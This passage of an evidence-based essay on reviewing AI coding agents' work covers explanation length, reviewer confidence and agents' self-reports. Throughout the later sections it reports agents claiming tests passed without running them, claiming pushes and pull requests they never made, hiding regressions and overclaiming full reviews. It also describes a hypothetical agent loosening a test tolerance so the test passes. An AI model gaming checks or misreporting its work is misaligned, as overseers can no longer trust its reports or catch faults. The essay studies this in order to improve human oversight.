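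Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. Developers can usually switch off whatever annoys them in a coding agent. A 30-second wait before each of 100 approval prompts would take 50 minutes, giving users who already write rules to avoid prompts another reason to do so.

Buçinca and colleagues think forcing works by interrupting quick, intuitive thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it makes relying on the AI take more time or effort. Both explanations fit the results, but they lead to different predictions if people can do other work during the 30 seconds. Participants in the experiment had little else to do, so thinking about the meal took no extra time, whereas a developer can answer email. If people are weighing time and effort, much of the benefit should then disappear.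 If the pause itself interrupts intuitive thinking, more of the benefit should remain, though it might fade as people got used to pausing. Participants answered only 13 questions with each design, too few to show whether the benefit fades over months of use.

### Whose loss is it?

The cost-benefit rule so far assumes that the reviewer bears the whole loss from an error, but when an employee misses one, most of the loss usually falls on her company. Suppose an error costs the company $1,000 and causes her embarrassment and extra work equivalent to a $100 loss. If checking a message takes $46 worth of her effort and has a 50% chance of finding an error that is there, it is worth it for her only when more than 92% of messages contain an error. It is worth it for the company whenever more than 9.2% do. When the error rate is between those two figures, skipping the check is sensible for her but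 leaves the company worse off.

Her incentive to check may also differ from the company's. The company pays her salary whether she checks or not, but 46 minutes of checking leaves her less time for work her manager can see. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they skipped review under time pressure. This difference in incentives could also explain part of the survey result on safety-critical software, if developers there expect someone else to catch the error later or to bear the consequences if nobody does.

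People seem to want more control when they answer for the outcome. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, developers accepted less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the result. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of an agent's code. In meetings, other people had to make decisions that relied on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked, and everyone in the room would have noticed if the developer didn't know.

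## Do longer explanations help reviewers judge, or only make them more confident?

When researchers have tested longer explanations, the extra text has mostly made readers more confident in the answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In principle, a longer explanation might help a reviewer who reads an agent's message without checking it, because she has only the text to judge by, and a longer text gives her more reasons and more details that could look wrong.

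A reader can become more confident without getting better at telling right messages from wrong ones, an ability researchers call sensitivity or discrimination. Suppose a reviewer estimates how likely each of four messages is to be right. The table gives her estimates for a short version of each message and for a longer version that makes the same claims.

| Message | Is it right? | Her confidence, short version | Her confidence, long version |
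|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 90% |
| B | No | 60% | 80% |
| C | Yes | 50% | 70% |
| D | No | 40% | 60% |

Her average confidence rises from 55% to 75%, although half the messages are right in both cases. Her discrimination stays the same. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong message in which she is more confident in the right one. She orders three of the four pairs correctly with either version, so her AUC is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1.

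Extra confidence can still do harm. Suppose she approves any message she rates above 65%. When the messages are short, she approves only A and rejects both wrong ones. When they are long, she approves A, B and C, and her catch rate falls from 100% to 50%. She could correct for this by requiring a rating above 85% for long messages, but she would have to know how much their length had raised her ratings.

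### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran this kind of test with real model answers. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, along with an AI model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some people got multiple-choice exam questions and others got trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

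The nine types of explanation combined three levels of certainty, low, medium and high ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"), with three levels of detail. The least detailed gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, with a median length of nine words. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones.

Readers were much more confident in an answer that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The added text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

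Both scores are close to guessing, probably in part because the researchers spread the three levels of certainty evenly across the questions, so "I am sure" did not indicate whether the answer was right. In a separate experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default, and their AUC was about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

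When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, readers could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than they could with the default explanations. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. An engineer could do more with an accurate "I am not sure", since she can run a test.

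Even the long explanations in this study were less than a tenth as long as a 1,500-word closing message. Participants were also told not to look up the trivia answers, so the study is a fair model of developers who skim a summary and move on without checking it. It can't show how a long message affects someone who reads it alongside the log.

Longer explanations can also make reviewers less willing to approve work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 4,551 judgments by AI models acting as reviewers on compliance tasks. Elaborate accounts of the procedure behind a piece of work made some of these reviewers confidently reject correct work, but didn't make them miss more errors. As with the human readers, the extra text changed how readily the reviewers approved work without making them better at spotting errors.

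### Right answers, wrong answers and the same rating

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each one, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to sources.

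| What came with the answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

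In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually sounded more natural. The results partly support the use of explanations, which raised acceptance by 11 points for right answers and by less than five for wrong ones, increasing participants' overall score from 44.5% to 47.7%. An explanation can give someone with a mistaken hunch a reason to abandon it. But the higher score was still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and Kim and colleagues don't report the gap between the two increases as statistically significant.

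The participants' ratings suggest that they weren't responding to the quality of the reasoning. On a seven-point scale of how well an explanation justified its answer, they gave an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When a wrong answer came on its own, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. For someone reviewing an agent, this could matter more than the added confidence, because asking a narrow question is often the easiest way to check the agent's work.

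Asking for a fuller explanation may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The three answers that changed all went from wrong to right, so the prompts helped in those cases, but 16 people are too few to tell how often they help.

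Reviewers may read an explanation in place of the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI system's advice about a shift plan while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They liked having explanations, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. So explanations don't always produce overreliance, even when they draw attention away from what people are supposed to be judging.

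A bad explanation is also hard to recognise with nothing to compare it to. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistant's explanations were deliberately false. Participants trusted the assistant about equally whichever kind of explanation it gave when they rated each response separately, but they ranked responses with false explanations lower when they compared them side by side. The study measured trust by asking people about it, and headlines are a matter of taste, so the result may not carry over to code. But a reviewer usually gets only one self-report per job, so she can't make the side-by-side comparison that helped the participants.

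### Good reasons for the wrong rejection

These experiments mostly used online participants and questions whose answers had no consequences. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used real submissions to a contest run by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 screeners (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) decided which of 48 health projects met the standard for the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or such a recommendation with a written rationale.

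Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a project. Giving reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a project or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a project on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were just as susceptible as other screeners.

Following the AI more often would be fine if the AI was right, so the study also used a panel of experts as the standard for good decisions. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. In it, both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help, but the rationales did no better than the bare recommendations. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that rationales led people to reject unconventional projects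 with high potential.

In the newest version of the study, the researchers now find that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). The rationales "substantially" increased the number of projects that screeners rejected but the panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figure for the increase, so its size is hard to judge.

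*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology firm Okoone's commentary on the study, reports roughly 75% agreement with GPT-4 in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among people working alone. If that is right, the rationales had little effect on how often screeners agreed with the AI overall. They changed which recommendations screeners followed, which a manager tracking only the agreement rate would have missed.

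The panel had just four members, according to Okoone, and its verdict is an opinion about which projects deserved a chance. A "wrongly rejected" project is one the panel would have advanced, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. Recommendations without rationales improved decisions in both of the later versions, so the problems with the rationales don't count against using AI to screen proposals.

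The difference between objective and subjective criteria also appears in agents' messages. If GPT-4 recommends rejecting a project because it has no working prototype, a screener can look for the prototype in the application. But if the reason is that the idea isn't innovative enough, she has nothing to look up, and a fluent paragraph may well persuade her. An agent's claim to have chosen the simplest repair is also subjective.

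Lane and colleagues' mouse-tracking data are consistent with this. When GPT-4 recommended failing a project on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the recommendation, especially if they had a rationale to examine. The rationale may have given them something to check, or people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

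### Why do models write so much?

One likely reason models write long explanations is that human raters unintentionally encouraged them to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, raters compare several answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. both cite research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. If raters share that preference, training will teach the model to write longer, more detailed answers even when the extra detail doesn't improve them.

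Like any other reviewer, a rater who doesn't have time to check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. Training on those ratings rewards whatever makes an answer look right to someone in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that this kind of training had made models' wrong answers more convincing to human judges. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model can satisfy raters by seeming right whenever they can't tell whether it is right.

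Steyvers and colleagues offer a second possible cause. A language model writes one piece of text after another, each chosen to fit what came before. Once it has written an answer, the most fitting continuation is an explanation that supports it. On this account, an agent that has just written "the bug is fixed" would tend to follow it with reasons to believe it.

We can't tell from either cause how much of a current agent's message is padding, because the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Steyvers and colleagues proposed both causes as hypotheses without testing them. People's preference for longer text is also much older than AI. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer-review experiment in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when the content was the same.

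### When an explanation gives an error away

Some explanations help readers catch mistakes. When Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Another explanation described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

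This benefit is real but modest. About 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues' averages imply that about 73% accepted the wrong answer when given no explanation, so even self-contradicting explanations were barely better than none. The contradictions also arose by accident in three questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons.

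Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found a larger effect. They showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. Workers said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with explanations. The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked individual statements to them, or noted what the answer had left out. Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 judgments without explanations and in 165 with them.

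The explanations worked partly because they were blunt. Those attached to weak answers stated the weakness, such as "no traceable origin", and the researchers had made sure the explanations were true. An agent that hasn't detected that its edit failed can't write such a warning. Even with the warnings, 135 of the 300 judgments didn't favour the better answer, and workers often said the weaker one was clearer or more practical. Six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the judgments, so the sample was narrower than the number of workers suggests.

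The successful explanations, like the highlighted routes in the large mazes, let the reader find a fault by looking at one or two things already in front of her, without specialist knowledge. A wrong route crossed a wall, the two population figures didn't fit the answer, and the weak answer carried a notice that it had no source.

Longer explanations make it harder for readers to discover mistakes by noticing contradictions. Kim and colleagues used explanations of fewer than 180 words, and they warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in a text that is long, complex or technical. A message with 20 claims contains 190 pairs of claims, and only one pair might be contradictory. Better writing could also make mistakes harder to discover, because a model that learns to avoid contradicting itself without making fewer mistakes removes one of the few clues that these readers managed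 to use.

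## What do agents' summaries of their own work leave out?

A reader who noticed every contradiction in an agent's message would still miss what the agent left out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured such omissions by comparing agents' self-reports with the logs of the same sessions. They studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 agent actions, from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The collection reflects early adopters, a limitation noted in *SWE-chat* (2026).

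### How the measure works

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report and had a small language model split it into claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or a command, software picked the first log entry containing that name. A language model tried to place the claims that this rule couldn't. Omission is then

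*omission* = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim matches) / (all logged actions)

Suppose an agent finishes a small job with the message "I added the table creation to the startup file. The build passes. I committed the change."

| Action in the log | Matching claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Search the code for "create table" | None |
| 2. Read the schema file | None |
| 3. Edit the startup file | "I added the table creation" |
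| 4. Run the build | "The build passes" |
| 5. Delete an old database script | None |
| 6. Run the build again | None |
| 7. Read the settings file | None |
| 8. Edit the settings file | None |
| 9. List the changed files | None |
| 10. Commit the change | "I committed the change" |

The claims match three of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Most of the other seven are routine, but the developer may well want to know that the agent deleted a database script. If the agent had mentioned the deletion instead of the commit, omission would still be 0.7, because the formula counts every action equally.

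In the 5,115 real sessions with both a log and a usable self-report, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949.

### Why is the figure so high?

The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims leave at least 55 of the 59 unmatched, and omission can't fall below 0.93. To lower it to 0.5, the agent would have to make 30 claims, each about a different action. Few developers would want to read that many. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

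The matching method also undercounts what some claims cover. "I updated all five handlers" refers to five edits but matches only one. Two claims about the same file can also match the same log entry. The language model accepted matches too readily, which makes omission look lower, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their figure conservative. But matching each claim to only one entry makes omission look higher, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

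Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could recover from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The F1 score combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of the log that they cover. It averaged 0.202 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the action record.

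Short reports also limit this score. A reader who lists four actions, all correct, from a log of 59 gets 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The model also had instructions not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, whereas a developer would assume that the agent had read a file before editing it.

Both figures therefore mostly reflect how short the reports are. The omission rate was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines. Such changes are only a rough sign of trouble, since developers also rework good code. Still, a reviewer can't tell which jobs need a closer look by finding the reports that cover least.

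### Reports that drift back towards the plan

Agents often change course partway through a job. On average they abandoned 28% of the steps in their stated plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report then resembled the work or the abandoned plan. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences is the largest number of steps that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Writing |*P*| for the number of steps in the plan, they calculated

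*divergence* = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*repair* = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

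In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, median repair (how much a report favours the plan over the log) was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to fit the log better when agents had followed their plans, and looked more like the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

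Some of this pattern follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only if the agent has departed from the plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any sequence that the report shares with the plan.

Labelling errors could strengthen the pattern further. The software labelled plans and reports by their wording, but it labelled logged actions by the tool and command the agent used. Suppose the plan and the report both said "check the tests", which the software labelled as reading a file, but the log recorded a command that ran the tests. An agent that did what it said would then seem to have abandoned its plan and reported the plan anyway. The correlation remained after adjustment for the lengths of the three sequences, but this adjustment addresses neither problem.

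The drift may therefore be weaker than the correlation suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also point out that it doesn't show that the reports are wrong about results. Still, it gives reviewers a reason not to treat agreement between a plan and a report as evidence of what the agent did, since the agent wrote both.

### Claims with no action behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand and published five beside a summary of each log.

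| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches of the test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an automated build, but no command creating a pull request | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
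| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | A command that reviews pull request 22 with a comment | Supported |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The tests in the first session might all have passed if the agent had run them. But the developer would reasonably read "All tests pass" as the result of a test run, and there wasn't one. Other reports gave numbers that nothing in the session could confirm, such as "added 62 new tests".

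The study doesn't establish how common such claims are, because its method for counting them failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that the simple rules couldn't classify. They then judged 99 of these claims themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 55, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model also judged more of the agent's claims to be supported, accepting 66 where they accepted 36.

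Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that the model labeled 35% of claims overall as unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from this figure. They think the true rate is higher because the model was so lenient. The hand-coded sample, which had 63 unsupported claims, can't give a better rate because it included only claims that were hard to match and was chosen to cover each type of verdict. Yang and colleagues' hand-annotated figure, 37% of reports, is a better guide and also comes from SWE-chat.

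Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what its work achieved. In some of the others, the agent misreported a check. One agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, filtered out all the output except a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

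Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

### Which omissions matter?

An omission can seriously harm the user if it hides a decision she would have contested. Suppose an agent can't get a payment test to pass, so it raises the permitted rounding error from one cent to one dollar and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, and the log contains the passing test run, so a reviewer who checks every claim in the report will approve the work. The same check would have exposed the problem if the agent had never run the tests.

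*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, describes an agent that recorded four regressions (results that had got worse) in the version it delivered but left them out of its final report. Every unsupported report claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, directly measured a harmful omission. They gave agents collections of files to review, such as the code for a payments service, and planted defects in them. The instructions asked agents to say how they had scoped the review, so keeping the report short didn't justify omitting this. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient count, agents left at least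 one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

| Run | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a full review | 53% | 58% |
| Incomplete, and the agent left the gap unmentioned | 28% | 42% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted the gap | 20% | 77% |
| Every file opened | Not applicable | 32% |

Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. When agents didn't mention the unread files, they missed 42% of the defects, and their users had no reason to suspect that anything had been skipped.

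These rates probably don't apply to ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small code repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. Most of the 14 agent set-ups never passed the shortcut off as a finished job, although each had only 12 chances. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the results differ because long or tedious work takes more effort to complete, while claiming to have completed it still takes little effort.

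Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims favours omission. One agent, for example, reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. A useful correction would say that it added six tooltips and name the place it missed. Deleting the claim would also remove the falsehood, but would tell the developer less.

### What do developers catch?

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They kept 16,118 such episodes. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own progress, usually by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. The developer tried it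 and immediately got an error about a missing database column.

Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. These figures may exaggerate how rarely agents correct themselves, because the researchers counted a problem only if a developer had complained about it. The data therefore exclude mistakes that agents noticed and fixed first, as well as omissions that nobody discovered.

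Misreporting made up a growing share of the problems between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message. But the growth wasn't statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions, which became a larger part of the data over time, so the changing mix could explain at least some of the rise. The studies by Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich aren't three independent samples, because Tang and colleagues also included the SWE-chat sessions.

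Reviewers of pull requests can compare the agent's description with the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23,247 pull requests from five agents. It scored each one automatically on whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. The score flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as badly mismatched. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

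The researchers also sorted 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22%, it understated the scope of the change. Another 19% were generic or placeholder text.

Maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. A single agent, GitHub Copilot, accounts for much of this gap, though the gap could also mean that maintainers notice false descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates would be about 62% and 82%, based on figures from Gong and colleagues. They advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the rejected work may have been unfinished.

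A mismatch rate of 1.7% is consistent with false or unsupported claims in 37% of reports, because comparing a description with the code tests only whether the agent made the edits it described. The same limit applies to the finding in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) that agents' descriptions were, on average, close in meaning to their code changes. In the running example, the description would have matched the code, because the agent did add the call that failed to create the tables.

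### The search that a summary leaves behind

A summary gives the reviewer less to read, but she still has to search the log for facts it omits. A typical session has 59 actions and a 60-word report containing four claims. Reading the report takes 15 seconds, and checking the claims at two minutes each takes eight minutes. If she then spends ten seconds on each of the 55 actions the report doesn't mention, she needs another nine minutes. Going through the entire log at that pace would take just under ten minutes, so the summary shortens her search for omissions by less than a minute.

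Since the report doesn't show a reader where to look, she might inspect the 55 actions in random order. If one of them matters, she will inspect 28 on average to find it. If she stops after ten, she has an 18% chance of finding it. If none of them matters, she has to inspect all 55 to be sure. An interface that links each claim to the log would make the claims quicker to check, but it wouldn't lead her to an omitted action, because the report makes no claim about it.

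She can do better than a random search by checking edits and commands first and file reads last. Software can also pick out some dangerous actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 actions that matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for someone to check each one. But the change to the permitted rounding error was an ordinary file edit, so a search for dangerous commands would miss it.

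In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. A reviewer can check a claim she doubts, but she can't check an edit she doesn't know about. Unless she knows that the agent always reports such edits, she can infer very little from a summary that doesn't mention one. If the agent had added a sentence saying that it had raised the permitted rounding error to a dollar, she wouldn't have needed the search.

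## Do shorter explanations bring back real review?

Shorter explanations save reading time, and a developer who would skim three pages may well read one paragraph properly. At 240 words a minute, cutting a 1,500-word message to 150 words saves about 5.6 minutes. Over the 80 messages that ten agents can produce in a day, that adds up to seven and a half hours.

But the agent has still done the same amount of work, and the reviewer has to recover anything important that the short message leaves out. A simple model adds the two kinds of time:

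*T* = *W*/*r* + *qAk*

As before, *W*/*r* is the reading time. *A* is the number of actions in the log, *k* is the time it takes to inspect each one, and *q* is the chance that the reviewer has to go through the log for something missing from the message. With 59 actions, the median in real coding sessions, and half a minute for each, going through the log takes 29.5 minutes.

Shortening the message therefore saves time overall only if it raises *q* by less than 19 percentage points. If the reviewer glances at each action for ten seconds, the limit is 57 points.

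The model doesn't include the time she spends checking claims, and brevity could save her even more time there. At two minutes a claim, cutting a message from 20 claims to four saves 32 minutes. That is a real saving if the other 16 claims described routine steps. But if one of them was false, she loses a statement she could have tested and found to be wrong, while the fault stays in the code.

### Padding and decisive details

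The table compares four messages that the agent could have written after it raised the permitted rounding error to make a payment test pass. We assume that the reviewer searches the whole log whenever the message doesn't mention the change.

| Message | Reading | Searching the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 words, mentions the change | 6.3 min | 0 | 6.3 min |
| 150 words, mentions the change | 0.6 min | 0 | 0.6 min |
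| 1,500 words, omits the change | 6.3 min | 29.5 min | 35.8 min |
| 150 words, omits the change | 0.6 min | 29.5 min | 30.1 min |

If the extra 1,350 words were padding, removing them saves 5.6 minutes whether or not the message mentions the change. If they contained the only mention of it, removing them adds almost 24 minutes. In practice, the reviewer would probably read the short message in 38 seconds and approve the change without searching, because nothing in the message would make her suspicious.

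At $60 an hour, the reading time saved is worth $5.63 per message. Suppose a missed change costs $1,000 and the reviewer would have noticed the sentence about it in the long message half the time. Removing such a sentence then costs $500 on average, so shortening costs more than it saves if it removes one from more than about 1.1% of messages.

The case for brevity is much stronger if she skims. Suppose she would notice the sentence 20% of the time in a long message but 80% in a short one. She then catches more of these changes with the short message, as long as it keeps the sentence more than a quarter of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show why a short message that sometimes omits the decisive detail can still be better than a complete one that she skims.

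Many real self-reports are already short, with a median of four claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions. Shortening them further would save little reading and wouldn't make false claims true.

### What happened when people simplified privacy notices

Privacy policies offer a longer record of attempts to make people read what they would rather skip. Under American self-regulation, visitors were supposed to read each website's policy and choose sites that protected their data.

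McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. The average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours. They valued that time at $781 billion a year nationwide, compared with about $21 billion for all US online advertising in 2007.

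McDonald and Cranor also gave each of 212 people one of six policies and asked them five questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. The shortest policy had 928 words and the longest had 6,329. After they removed 44 outliers, the median times for the six policies were all between 18 and 26 minutes. Reading 928 words takes less than four minutes, so it could account for only about a fifth of the time people spent on the shortest policy. They probably spent most of the rest finding the answers. McDonald and Cranor note that they could have lengthened or shortened the total time by changing the number of questions. A reviewer's time similarly depends on how many claims she checks.

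Simplifying the text may not help readers understand it either. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) ran a survey about risky sexual behaviour and randomly varied the format of its privacy notice. Simplifying the notice according to best practices had "little or no effect" on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal, or what rights they expected to have.

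The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes a version of the experiment that was presented at a conference. Six notices stated the same policy but differed in how much they used clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type, while a control group saw a blank screen. The notices that followed best practice plainly told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. People were satisfied with this policy, and so were those who saw the blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures were useless, so he and Chilton circulated their draft before collecting the data, which makes it harder to suspect them of fitting the study to the result.

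A later experiment found more support for shorter texts. In *The Shorter the Better?*, Meier, Schäwel and Krämer (2020) asked 305 people, mostly students, to create an account on a social network. Before signing up, some could read a privacy policy of about 2,000 words, and others a version of about 335 words. People with the short policy spent less time on it but learned more about the network's practices, because they spent more time on each word. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's review of earlier research, also lists shortening and standard summary tables among the promising ways to improve understanding.

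The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Ben-Shahar and Chilton changed how a notice presented its policy, whereas Meier and colleagues cut about five sixths of the words. Meier and colleagues also selected the most important information and turned paragraphs into bullet points, so length wasn't the only difference. An agent that shortens its own report also has to choose which information is most important.

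Reviewers of agents are only partly comparable to website visitors. A reviewer is paid to read and can send the work back, while a visitor usually has to accept the policy or leave. Both face a stream of similar texts about problems that may never occur, so reviewers probably feel some of the same reluctance. However, the knowledge test in the social network experiment measured whether people had taken in what the policy said, and a reviewer can take in an agent's whole message and still approve a false claim.

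### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train models to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems with known answers. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored its solutions. Each round of training had these steps:

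1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
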